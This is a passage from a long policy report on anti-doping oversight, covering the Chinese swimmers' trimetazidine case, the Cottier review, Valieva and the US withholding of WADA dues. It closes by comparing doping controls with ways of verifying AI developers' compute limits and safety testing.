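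The return of Russian athletes makes it more urgent to test them well. Bańka told Reuters in November 2026 that WADA's trust in RUSADA remained "very low" and that the ITA should test Russian athletes as often as possible, Lenta.ru reported. He had used almost the same words about trust in the Russian system four years earlier, according to Peoples Gazette's *Olympics Ban* (2022).

An agency can't be kept out merely because others distrust it. RUSADA can challenge a refusal at CAS, where it would have to prove that it had met the conditions for reinstatement, including that it works independently and without improper outside interference. RUSADA can document its budget, staff and rules, but it is much harder to prove that no official will intervene the next time a champion tests positive. Testing by the ITA gives rivals some protection in the meantime, because a positive result then goes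 to an organisation outside Russia.

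## The dispute over WADA's own neutrality

American officials of both parties distrust WADA, which itself distrusts the Russian agency. The United States has not paid its WADA dues for 2024, 2025 or 2026, mainly because WADA accepted China's explanation for the positive tests of 23 swimmers. The dispute is about whether WADA applies its rules equally to powerful countries, and who is entitled to check whether it does.

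### Who runs WADA and who pays for it

Governments help run WADA, which supervises their own countries' anti-doping agencies. Governments and the Olympic Movement have equal representation on WADA's Foundation Board, which approves the budget, and on its Executive Committee, which makes most other major decisions. Governments fill their seats by region. In April 2023 the sports ministers of the Americas elected the United States to lead their 41-member association, which gave Rahul Gupta a seat on the Executive Committee. Gupta was then director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy, the White House office that pays the American dues to WADA.

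WADA's budget for 2027 is $56.3 million, 8.5% more than in 2026, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). Benin and Botswana each owed $1,365 for 2026, while the United States owed $3,957,756, or nearly 8% of that year's budget.

The Olympic Movement matches what governments pay, so WADA risks losing two dollars for every dollar a government withholds. The missing American payment for 2026 could cost it up to about 15% of its budget. Sports bodies could prevent this by paying their full share even if governments didn't, but they would then fund more than half of WADA, which would break the equal split agreed in 1999.

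### Twenty-three positives in Shijiazhuang

CHINADA, China's national anti-doping agency, collected 60 urine samples from 39 swimmers at a national championship in Shijiazhuang around New Year 2021. The Beijing laboratory found trimetazidine in 28 samples from 23 swimmers. Trimetazidine is a heart drug that may protect cells when oxygen is low. WADA bans it at all times and in any amount.

WADA later hired a Swiss prosecutor to review the case, and the resulting *Investigation Report* (Cottier, 2024) set out CHINADA's evidence for contamination. The concentrations were tiny. The highest was 1.7 nanograms per millilitre, and 22 of the samples were below 1 nanogram per millilitre. The swimmers came from different clubs and provinces. More than two months after the event, Chinese public authorities took 910 samples from the hotel where the visiting teams had stayed. They found traces of the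 drug on carts that held seasoning containers, in a kitchen drain and in a ventilation hood. On 15 June 2021 CHINADA decided that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food and that nobody had broken the rules.

Cottier asked Xavier Declèves, a French pharmacologist, to examine the science. Declèves ruled out an effective dose during the competition. But a swimmer who had stopped taking normal doses five to 11 days earlier could have had the same traces, and Declèves found no pharmacological reason to prefer either this explanation or contamination. He leaned towards contamination on other grounds, including that all the swimmers who tested positive had stayed at one hotel. This is weak evidence, because every team except the local club stayed there.

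The order of the results is more helpful. Eight of 21 samples were positive on 1 January, seven of 20 on 2 January and 13 of 18 on 3 January, whereas positives should have become rarer if the swimmers had been clearing a drug they took in December. Seven swimmers tested negative earlier in the competition and positive only on the last day, while two went from positive to a final negative. Declèves warned that drinking more or less water can move a trace above or below the detectable level, so no single swimmer's sequence proves much. Together, the results still fit continuing exposure in Shijiazhuang better than earlier doping.

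The main weakness in CHINADA's account is that nobody found the source of the trimetazidine. Contaminated meat explains many positive tests for clenbuterol, which some farmers give to livestock, but trimetazidine has no such use, and WADA knew of no earlier group contamination with it. Investigators found no hotel employee who took the drug, and the nearest factory making it was more than 200 kilometres away.

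The quantities are also hard to square with the contamination explanation. Olivier Rabin, WADA's senior science director, estimated that each swimmer would have had to swallow "a few micrograms". The hotel traces measured at most 0.2 nanograms per millilitre, and five litres of liquid at that concentration would contain only one microgram. The food in January must therefore have been much more contaminated than anything investigators found in the spring.

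Rabin remained doubtful but thought WADA had to accept the contamination explanation because the agency could not rule it out. His colleague Irene Mazzoni also found it hard to believe but agreed to close the case. FINA, the swimming federation, had filed a precautionary appeal and withdrew it on 21 July, days before the Olympic swimming events began in Tokyo. WADA closed its file on 31 July. Several of the 23 swimmers competed in Tokyo, and some won medals.

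### The case against WADA's decision

The public learned of the positive tests only in April 2024, from *The New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD. American critics argue that China broke the required procedure and that WADA let it.

Strict liability required the swimmers to explain how the drug got into their bodies, but CHINADA did this for them. It sent questionnaires and interviewed some of them, but did not provisionally suspend them or formally notify them of a case. USADA also complained that CHINADA had waited more than two weeks after the laboratory's report to start its investigation. Cottier's own legal expert found serious departures from the rules. Travis Tygart, USADA's chief executive, drew on this finding and, in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA's Full Cottier Report*, accused WADA's management of doing nothing about the departures.

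WADA's scientists also seem to have asked the wrong question. They looked for evidence that would rule out contamination, but on appeal the swimmers would have had to show that contamination was more likely than not. If arbitrators had put its probability at 40% and divided the other 60% among doping, medicines and supplements, the swimmers would have lost even though nobody could rule out contamination.

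WADA's outside lawyers thought an appeal would probably fail, because contamination looked plausible and other explanations would be hard to prove. They may well have been right, but an appeal would have put the evidence before arbitrators who worked for neither CHINADA nor WADA. Even a finding that the swimmers were not at fault would normally have become public.

WADA defends its decision not to appeal the Chinese case partly by pointing to its treatment of other groups. In 2011, 109 footballers from 19 teams tested positive for clenbuterol at the under-17 World Cup in Mexico, and 14 tennis players staying at one hotel in Acapulco later tested positive for the same drug. WADA had not appealed in these or other group cases, which suggests a general leniency towards groups more than a preference for China. However, those cases happened where livestock farmers commonly used the drugs, and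 WADA had no comparable explanation for the drug in the Chinese case.

### What the Cottier review settled

WADA asked Cottier whether it had favoured China or acted improperly, and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He found no favouritism or outside interference and considered the decision reasonable. ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'* quoted WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, welcoming both conclusions while accepting that there were lessons to learn.

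The rest of Cottier's report is more critical of WADA. CHINADA told WADA about the positive tests in March 2021, wrote again in April and sent a draft decision for comment on 31 May. WADA began work only when the final decision arrived in mid-June. It kept its analysis in scattered emails, which Cottier found so disorganised that he wrote of the "non-existence of the file". It also did not formally tell anyone that it would not appeal. He also thought WADA should have objected to CHINADA's departures from procedure, even if they made no difference to the result.

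Cottier records a telephone call on 16 June 2021 between Niggli and China's vice-minister of sports, who also sat on WADA's Foundation Board. They were discussing the Beijing laboratory's preparations for the 2022 Winter Olympics when the vice-minister raised the swimmers' case and offered cooperation through CHINADA. Cottier found no sign that this influenced WADA, but WADA needed the Chinese state's help with an Olympic laboratory in the same weeks that it had to decide whether to appeal in the case of China's swimmers.

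WADA also had financial ties to China. According to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, China made payments to WADA on top of its dues, including $500,000 for intelligence and investigations. In May 2023 WADA also agreed to a partnership with ANTA, a Chinese sportswear company that sponsors the national swimming team. The agreement came almost two years after the decision and so cannot have caused it, but it made WADA's neutrality harder to defend once the case became public.

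Cottier's methods determine how far his review can reassure a sceptic. Forensic experts from the University of Lausanne searched WADA's messages with a wider set of keywords and gave him the additional documents they found, so it is unlikely that WADA hid an incriminating email from him. But WADA's general counsel, Ross Wenzel, had sorted the original files for the review, and he had helped examine the case in 2021 as an outside lawyer. Cottier did not formally interview the staff involved. The Beijing laboratory still had the samples, but he decided that reanalysing them in another country was unnecessary because nobody had alleged falsification.

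Gupta (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. Rahul Gupta*, objected that WADA's management had imposed Cottier on its own boards and that Cottier had ties to Jacques Antenen, a former WADA auditor. WADA had also appointed McLaren, and most of its critics accept his findings, but he was investigating Russia rather than WADA itself. When a verifier is under investigation, its opponents have good reason to want a say in who investigates and what questions the investigator asks.

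### Valieva and the experiment WADA stopped

Kamila Valieva, a 15-year-old Russian figure skater, tested positive for the same drug in a sample from December 2021. The result emerged during the Beijing Winter Olympics, after she had helped the Russian team win its event. RUSADA suspended her provisionally in February 2022, and its disciplinary committee lifted the suspension the next day. CAS let her continue competing in Beijing while the case was open. The committee later found her not at fault, and WADA appealed.

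Valieva's side argued that she had eaten a strawberry dessert made by her grandfather, who might have cut his heart tablets on the same surface. CAS accepted that contamination was scientifically plausible but found no proof that she had eaten a contaminated dessert at the relevant time. It disqualified her and banned her for four years, and the American team moved up to gold.

The appeal succeeded, but it later raised questions about the independence of WADA's investigators. According to ABC News' *'Stop that urgently.' Possible path to innocence for Russian skater*, RUSADA wanted to know whether residue from a cut tablet could cause a positive test. WADA's intelligence and investigations department put it in touch with Martial Saugy, a former laboratory director, whose experiment showed that it could. When Niggli learned of the draft, he texted the head of the department that "we have to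 stop that urgently". Neither WADA nor RUSADA pursued the experiment further, and CAS decided the case without it.

Niggli's concern was understandable because one part of WADA was helping produce evidence for an athlete whom another part might face in court. But WADA's own standard requires investigators to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, and their department is supposed to be independent of the director general. It has little independence if he can stop its work because the result is inconvenient. The experiment probably would not have helped Valieva's case, because CAS had already accepted its main point, but it might matter more in another case.

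| | 23 Chinese swimmers | Valieva |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to explain the drug | CHINADA took on the task | The athlete |
| Evidence of contamination | Traces in a hotel kitchen, no known source | Plausible science, no proof about the dessert |
| Provisional suspension | None | Lifted after a day |
| First public report | More than three years after the tests | During the Olympics |
| Did WADA appeal? | No | Yes |
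| Result | No violation | Four-year ban |

WADA had some reason to treat the cases differently, because 23 positives from several clubs at one event suggest a shared source, which a single positive does not. But procedure also made a large difference, since nobody required the swimmers to prove how the drug had entered their bodies, and Valieva's defence failed because she could not prove this.

### WADA's charge against USADA

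In August 2024 WADA accused USADA of breaking the Code. It said that from about 2011 to 2014 USADA had let at least three athletes with serious violations keep competing while they worked as undercover informants. In one case, according to WADA, USADA never published the violation or disqualified the athlete's results. USADA replied that informants had helped it and federal investigators pursue the people who supplied drugs.

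The Code lets agencies reduce an athlete's penalty in return for substantial help, but WADA argued that it does not let them leave a known doper in competition without a sanction. Rivals who lost to an informant had much the same grievance as those who lost to the Chinese swimmers, because in both cases a national agency had kept a violation or a positive test secret and let its own athlete compete. USADA's aim of catching suppliers may have been worthwhile, but a foreign athlete could not check whether the agency was also protecting an American.

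The charge weakens USADA's claim to be a disinterested critic, but it does not answer the criticism of WADA's 2021 decision. Cottier also found that in 2023 USADA had passed on a whistleblower's allegations about the swimmers. According to Cottier, WADA replied that it knew of the cases and wanted any new evidence, but USADA did not follow up.

### Three years without American dues

American dissatisfaction with WADA began before the Chinese case. The first Trump administration sought reforms after the Russian scandal, and a 2020 government study concluded that the United States did not get its money's worth, according to KSTP's *Squabble grows as US government holds back 2024 funding*. Congress then gave the drug policy office discretion to withhold payment.

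Gupta used this power at the end of 2024. He had asked WADA to accept six conditions:

- carry out reforms based on the Cottier review and a parallel one by the swimming federation
- undergo an independent audit of how it applies the Code
- consult the Executive Committee before decisions that carry serious legal or reputational risks
- withdraw litigation that affected USADA, and speed up the end of an ethics case against the US government
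- stop planning sanctions for governments that withhold dues
- ensure that the United States kept its Executive Committee seat

The first three would have made WADA easier to hold to account, and other countries might have welcomed them. The last three protected the United States or its agency in particular. If WADA had agreed to drop a legal action and guarantee a seat in return for its largest contribution, it would have had trouble refusing similar terms to China.

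WADA declined to attach conditions to the dues. International Business Times' *US Withholds $3.6 Mln Payment To WADA After No Audit* reported that the United States lost its Executive Committee seat in January 2025 because WADA's statutes bar representatives of countries that have not paid. WADA was applying a general rule, though Gupta called the loss of the seat a "power-driven maneuver". The governments of the Americas chose the United States again in April 2025, and WADA refused to seat its representative.

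| Dues for | Unpaid amount | President when the payment was missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3,624,983 | Biden |
| 2025 | $3,842,482 | Trump |
| 2026 | $3,957,756 | Trump |
| Total | $11,425,221 | |

In February 2026 Congress made the audit a legal condition for releasing the $3.7 million its spending law set aside for WADA. "External anti-doping experts and experienced independent auditors" must carry it out, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*. The audit has to show that WADA's two governing bodies are operating consistently with their duties.

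WADA replied that dues are not conditional and that it already undergoes enough auditing. eNCA's *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues* lists an annual audit by the accounting firm PwC, a risk and audit committee formed in 2022, and an internal auditor engaged in 2025. WADA's programme for monitoring Signatories also has accreditation from the International Organization for Standardization. WTOP's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand* (2026) reported that Sara Carter, Gupta's successor, rejected this answer and said the United States would "not be bullied or manipulated into paying dues".

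WADA's existing audits do not fully meet the American demand, because an accountant can confirm that WADA spent its money properly without examining why it ignored three messages about the swimmers. An outside review of how WADA selects cases for appeal would be useful, and WADA demands something similar from national agencies. But WADA has reason to resist an audit that one government has made a condition of payment, because that government could reject the result and keep withholding the money.

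Both sides have other ways to apply pressure. Carveth reports that WADA has considered keeping officials from countries that withhold dues away from major events, though its Executive Committee postponed a decision in March 2026. According to Gupta, the IOC added a clause to Salt Lake City's contract for the 2034 Winter Olympics that lets it withdraw the Games if American authorities do not respect WADA's "supreme authority". Tygart stressed in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on the U.S. Government Withholding* that the statutes do not penalise American athletes for unpaid dues. They can still compete, which makes it politically easier for Washington to keep withholding.

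The missing money has hurt WADA, but the agency can still operate. WADA ran a $3.1 million deficit in 2024, then left posts vacant, replaced some meetings with video calls and cut research funding. Its risk and audit committee now considers finances WADA's biggest risk, partly because Russia's contributions are also missing. Yet by September WADA had received 88% of government dues for 2026, and its budget is set to grow in 2027.

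### Handing tests to the ITA

WADA and the sports bodies have responded to doubts about neutrality partly by taking work away from organisations with an obvious interest in the result. The International Testing Agency (ITA) says it ran programmes for 89 federations in 2026 and tested at more than 1,000 events.

The ITA is more independent of each federation than the federation's own staff, but it has close links to the Olympic Movement and to WADA. ITA's *Structure* explains that the IOC established the agency as a foundation. The sports movement proposes candidates for its board, and a panel set up by WADA vets them. WADA sits on the board only as a non-voting observer, because a vote would give it a role in running an organisation it supervises.

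Jacques Antenen, whose ties to Cottier had troubled American critics, became the ITA's chair in January 2026. ITA (2025) describes him as a former head of the police in the Swiss canton of Vaud with more than 25 years of auditing and disciplinary work in sport. Nothing suggests he is unfit for the post, but outsiders notice that the same few people often move among the organisations that are supposed to check one another.

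The ITA would not have run the tests in Shijiazhuang, because the event was a Chinese domestic championship, for which CHINADA was responsible. The ITA might have helped with the appeal. The swimming federation now has the ITA manage its cases. Its executive director told Cottier that, as far as he knew, it had never appealed against a national agency's decision unless WADA also appealed.

Two rights of appeal offer much less protection if one body always follows the other's decision. The ITA adds protection only if it is willing to recommend an appeal when WADA has declined to make one.

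### Keeping host agencies out of Olympic test planning

A national agency has a conflict of interest when its country hosts a championship, because it may want to spare the home favourite a test or direct attention to a rival. A WADA working group recommended in June 2026 that an independent body plan the tests, choose the athletes and manage the results at major events. Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) quoted Bańka's argument that this would protect events from allegations of bias "whether justified or not".

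The July draft covered the Olympics, the Paralympics and senior world championships in Olympic sports, according to *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The Executive Committee unanimously approved a narrower rule on 10 September. It applies to the Olympics and Paralympics from 1 January 2027, and federations can choose whether to adopt it for their own events, according to 相's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026), also for Xinhua. The host's agency may not help plan the tests or select athletes for testing. Testers from the host country may not test its athletes unless there is no reasonably practicable alternative.

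Los Angeles, host of the 2028 Summer Olympics, will be among the first affected. On 4 September Carter asked the IOC's representatives to vote against the rule, arguing that it would raise costs, complicate the organisers' work and make it harder to deliver clean Games. The United States had no vote because of its unpaid dues.

Some of these drawbacks are real. Organisers may need to bring in more foreign testers, and an agency that knows its own athletes can often target tests better than outsiders can. But the rule still lets the host's agency share intelligence, work with the police and arrange logistics. The exception for cases where the rule is impracticable also limits the drawbacks, though a host could abuse it by recruiting too few foreign testers. The US government's objection is hard to reconcile with its demand that WADA accept more outside scrutiny. Rivals have as much reason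 to worry about an American agency choosing which Americans to test as Americans have to worry about CHINADA.

The rule deals with only part of what went wrong at Sochi in 2014. Independent planners would have made it harder for officials to control which Russians were tested, but they would not have stopped the security service from opening bottles after the samples reached the laboratory.

### What national agencies mean by independence

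National anti-doping agencies argue that governments and sports bodies should stay out of testing. *Independence of the Doping Control Process* (2026), from the agencies' international association, iNADO, defines independence as freedom from other people's control, guidance or influence. It applies this definition to the whole process, because a government can protect an athlete by delaying an investigation as well as by cancelling a test.

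iNADO's examples include several democracies. Canada's athletics federation was responsible both for winning medals and for policing doping when the sprinter Ben Johnson tested positive at the 1988 Olympics. The Australian Institute of Sport had the same two tasks, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded that its drug testing policy was "worse than no drug program at all", since a doped athlete could use it to appear clean. Australia later created a separate agency, but a court heard evidence that the government had tried to influence the conduct and timing of its investigation into professional football and rugby in 2013.

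The Code has required national agencies to be independent since 2015. iNADO wants the same principle applied to international federations and the organisations that manage testing for them, but the 2027 Code only encourages federations to separate anti-doping from the rest of their work, as far as their resources allow.

iNADO represents the national agencies, so it has an interest in turning attention to the federations. Its argument is still sound, because federations also lose from scandals. Operational independence also leaves the problem of money. An agency can make every testing decision itself and still know that the ministry paying its staff will decide next year's budget after seeing how the national team performed.

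### Money from those it has to judge

WADA has the same problem on a larger scale, because it needs money from powerful countries and must be able to rule against them. No single government pays enough to close WADA by withholding its contribution, which explains why it could refuse the American conditions for three years. If the United States had provided half of the budget, WADA might have had to choose between accepting the conditions and dismissing most of its staff.

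Replacing the missing dues with gifts could make matters worse. In March 2026 Bańka thanked Kazakhstan for extra research money, according to the Olympic Council of Asia's *WADA thanks Kazakhstan for additional support* (2026). WADA held its annual meetings in Astana that November. There is no evidence that Kazakhstan received anything improper in return. But a fixed contribution is easier to defend than a gift, which the donor can stop at any time without giving a reason or losing a seat.

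WADA could also accept outside scrutiny without letting a government use its dues to control it. The United States might pay its arrears to a third party, which would release the money once an audit was complete, even if the auditor agreed with WADA about the swimmers. Governments and sports bodies could choose the auditor together, with neither WADA's management nor Washington having the final say, and WADA would have to open its decisions to inspection. The two sides exchanged letters in the weeks before the November meetings, but the dues remain unpaid.

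## What the testing chain suggests for checking AI developers

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord containing voluntary AI safety commitments. The six have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They are now in much the same position as athletes who have promised not to dope.

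Suppose rival AI developers promise to keep every training run below an agreed amount of computing and to test each new model for dangerous abilities before their own staff use it. A training run is the period, often weeks or months, in which thousands of chips adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it might lose ground to less cautious rivals.

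In *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper summarised in the newsletter Import AI (2026), AI firms that trust one another moderately may either all stop or all keep racing, and each outcome is stable once everyone expects it. In the simple doping game, by contrast, an athlete gained by doping whether or not the rival doped. If the paper's model is right, proof that the other firms have stopped could be enough to make stopping the better choice.

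Researchers have mostly looked to fields other than anti-doping for a model of AI verification. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, matched 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency to possible AI equivalents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on nuclear, chemical-weapons and financial rules. No published work appears to compare AI verification with anti-doping, so the link-by-link comparison below is this report's own reasoning, though the technical proposals come from the named sources.

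| Link in the testing chain | Possible counterpart | State of the work in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location filings | Declared chips and training runs | Companies keep logs, but no central body collects them |
| Surprise tests | Unannounced inspections of randomly chosen runs | Detailed proposals and small prototypes |
| Sealed and split samples | Fingerprints of logs and weights, with a second copy elsewhere | Designs and small pilots |
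| Accredited laboratories | Evaluators tested on known cases | Auditors, and proposals to license them |
| Biological passport | A record of normal computing and power use | Simulations |
| Stored samples | Old weights and logs kept for new tests | Methods that are still costly for large models |

### Declaring chips and training runs

A developer's version of a whereabouts filing would list its chips, their locations and the large jobs they ran. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a format in which, for each job, the company would log the chip-hours, chip type, time and person responsible. For research jobs, it would also log the code and datasets. The company would publish totals, for example every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

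Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI, except switching off the chips, needs accounts of this kind. Even a rule about testing models before internal use depends on them, because nobody can enforce it on unmonitored computers. For that rule, the filing would also have to give the date staff first used each model and the version evaluators tested.

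A verifier can check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing that the chips could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual formula:

computing = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second, and runs them at 40% of their peak speed for 30 days. It can perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. If its declared and verified jobs add up to 8 × 10²⁴, then 2.4 × 10²⁴ are unexplained. This is too little for a run that exceeds a limit of 5 × 10²⁴, but three months of such gaps would be enough, so the verifier has to add up the gaps over the length of a plausible run.

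An honest developer's accounts may not balance either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, which leaves a third of the chips' work unexplained. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing could limit the error in their disclosures to about 6%. For a company with 500,000 of the chips in the example, 6% of a month's computing is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the smaller site's output for the month. Such accounts can reveal a large change in how a developer uses its chips, but they are too coarse to enforce a low limit on single runs.

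The accounts also cover only chips that the verifier knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden capacity to become the weakest point of any agreement as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

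### Choosing what to inspect

A data centre stays in one place, so inspectors do not need a daily 60-minute slot to find it. They can surprise a developer by not revealing which site, run or log they will examine next. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and six include "challenge inspections", short-notice visits to a place the verifier chooses.

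*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) goes further and proposes stationing inspectors inside the companies. The inspectors could question employees, visit data centres and read internal messages, code and computing logs, but could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes.

Inspectors still have to choose what to examine closely. Suppose that a developer declares 100 training runs, that two of them break the rule and that a thorough inspection always reveals this. If inspectors pick ten runs at random, they miss both offenders only if both are among the 90 runs left over. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

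1 − (90/100 × 89/99) = 19%.

| Runs inspected out of 100 | If 1 breaks the rule | If 2 do | If 10 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 67% |
| 30 | 30% | 51% | 98% |
| 69 | 69% | 91% | Nearly 100% |

If two of 100 declared runs break the rules, inspectors need to examine 69 at random to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two. Even examining all 100 would not catch undeclared runs.

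Inspectors can improve these odds by concentrating on the riskiest runs, as anti-doping agencies do with athletes. If both offenders are among the 20 largest runs and inspectors check ten of those 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one rises from 19% to 76%. Repeating the inspections also helps. If the developer declares 100 new runs every quarter and two of them break the rule each time, ten random inspections a quarter have a 57% chance of finding an offender within a year.

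In a large collection of records, the number of random checks needed to find a violation depends mainly on the share of records that break the rule. If 2% of a million small jobs break it, 114 random checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. But 114 checks would almost certainly miss a single forbidden training run among a million jobs. Inspectors should therefore give large jobs a higher chance of selection, as Dean and Larsen recommend for the projects that companies describe in their disclosures.

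### Replaying part of a run

Inspectors also need a way to check that a run happened as the developer declared. A large run is too expensive to repeat in full, so researchers have developed methods for repeating small parts of it.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an audit for customers who pay another company to adapt a model. The company records every training step and regularly saves the complete state of the training process. It seals these records before a random draw determines which steps the auditor will examine. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the record. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the researchers reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit.

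The sampling arithmetic is the same as for whole runs. If an auditor checks ten of 200 steps, the chance of catching a single false step is 5%, and the chance of catching at least one of ten false steps is 41%. Xia and colleagues also used the company's own reports of training progress to decide where to look. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests involving changes to the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. In a test where the reports were no help, targeting made the audit 38% longer. Targeted drug tests have the same weakness when an agency's suspicions are no better than chance.

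The method has worked on real hardware, but only in a small prototype. ReplayAudit's longest integrated tests had 200 steps, while a frontier training run can use thousands of chips for months. The method also checks only whether the company carried out the agreed calculation, and a run that does so can still produce a dangerous model.

### Fingerprints in place of sealed bottles

Records are useful as evidence only if nobody can change them later. Developers could seal them with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work out the contents from the hash alone. A verifier that holds the hash of a training log can later check whether the log it receives is the original, without having read it earlier.

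*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would apply this to everything entering or leaving a data centre. It would copy the traffic on the cables and send only hashes of it to the verifier. The operator would keep the originals and produce some on request for a separate secure facility to check. Passive optical splitters would let the operator see exactly what the verifier receives, so neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had built. According to the paper, 3,200 random requests would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records. Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

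A laboratory holds both the A and B bottles, but in this arrangement the developer holds the data and the verifier holds only the seal. That protects secrets well but helps little if the developer loses or destroys the original. The verifier could prove that a file was missing but would not know what it contained, as happened with some of the Moscow data. An agreement could require an encrypted second copy outside the developer's control, with the key split between the developer and the verifier. It could also treat a missing original as a breach in itself, as CAS did when RUSADA failed to deliver authentic data.

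Model weights need fingerprints as well. Under the second promise, the verifier must know that staff are using the model that evaluators tested. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists this among the claims that verification tools should be able to prove. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that fingerprints the weights at every update and occasionally replays an update to check it. The method was tested on models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. At the largest size, training with it took up to 1.19 times as long and needed up to 1.11 times as much memory. A verifier can use the resulting record to check whether particular data went into the model without the developer having to reveal how it trained the model.

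A sealed record can still be false, so in a data centre, replays and physical measurements would have to do the job of the tester who watches the athlete give the sample.

Engineers have begun to test the equipment. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification tools and publishes the results, including failures. WADA similarly requires an institution independent of the manufacturer to test sample bottles, but Lucid, which owns the test site, develops verification tools itself.

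### Testing the evaluators

Somebody then has to judge whether a model is dangerous or a log shows a violation. The closest counterparts to accredited laboratories are the outside auditors described in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), who would see information that companies do not publish. According to the think tank Third Way, draft bills in the US Congress would create independent verification organisations for this work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that one such framework assumes a network of private assessors that would have to be built from scratch.

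A verifier could copy WADA's blind tests of laboratories by giving evaluators two similar models, only one of which has been trained to have a dangerous skill, and seeing whether they can tell which is which. In a double-blind version, a cooperating developer would submit the model with the dangerous skill as if it were a new product. The verifier could also test log auditors by giving them records that contain one planted run above the limit.

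Showing that an evaluator is reliable takes many tests. An evaluator that misses 10% of planted problems has about a 5% chance of finding 29 in a row, so ruling out a miss rate that high with 95% confidence takes 29 straight successes. WADA usually sends a laboratory fewer test samples than that in a year, and a model with a planted problem is much harder to make than a spiked urine sample. An evaluator may also recognise a model it has already tested. Several verifiers would probably have to share a secret collection of models with planted problems.

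Evaluators also have a harder task than chemists. A laboratory looks for a known molecule and can measure the smallest amount its instruments detect. An evaluator who fails to get dangerous instructions out of a model has learned only that the methods tried did not work. The evaluator should again report "no violation found" and describe the tests and the access they had.

### A passport for data centres

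Power use could serve as a data centre's biological passport, because training a model and running the finished model for users (inference) draw electricity in different patterns. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load that keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months. The load from inference varies with demand.

During training, AI chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting this cycle with a meter on a building's power supply. The meter needs to take only two readings a second and could be outside the operator's control. In simulations of sites that had declared only inference and made no attempt to hide training, the method detected at least 96%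 of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look, as with the blood passport, and not directly to a charge. The evidence is also entirely simulated, so the next step is to take measurements from real data centres, with their cooling systems and mixtures of jobs.

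A true passport would compare each site with its own history. The verifier would need months of readings and logs from periods it had already checked to learn how much the site's power use normally varies. This is harder than tracking an athlete, whose haemoglobin stays within a fairly narrow range for years, because a developer may double its number of chips or change its software within months. The verifier would have to reset the baseline after each declared change.

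### Keeping old models and logs

A great advantage of stored weights over stored urine is that evaluators can test a perfect copy as often as they like without using it up. If somebody develops a better test for dangerous abilities in 2029, evaluators could run it on models from 2027 to see whether the original tests missed something, as the IOC did when it retested its samples from Beijing and London.

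Under the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator must keep every original for as long as the agreement requires. This adds storage costs and leaves a collection of old models that thieves might want. Cryptography could limit how much anyone needs to see. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a method called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later ask questions about the data and weights and get answers with a mathematical proof, without seeing either. However, such proofs are still too expensive for routine training of large models, according to *OVIG* (2026).

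Late discovery also does less good with AI than in sport. The IOC could give Chaunté Lowe her bronze medal eight years late, but nobody can undo the harm a dangerous model has done in two years of use. Keeping old records would mainly deter developers from cutting corners and help evaluators learn which of their tests had failed.

### A handful of developers

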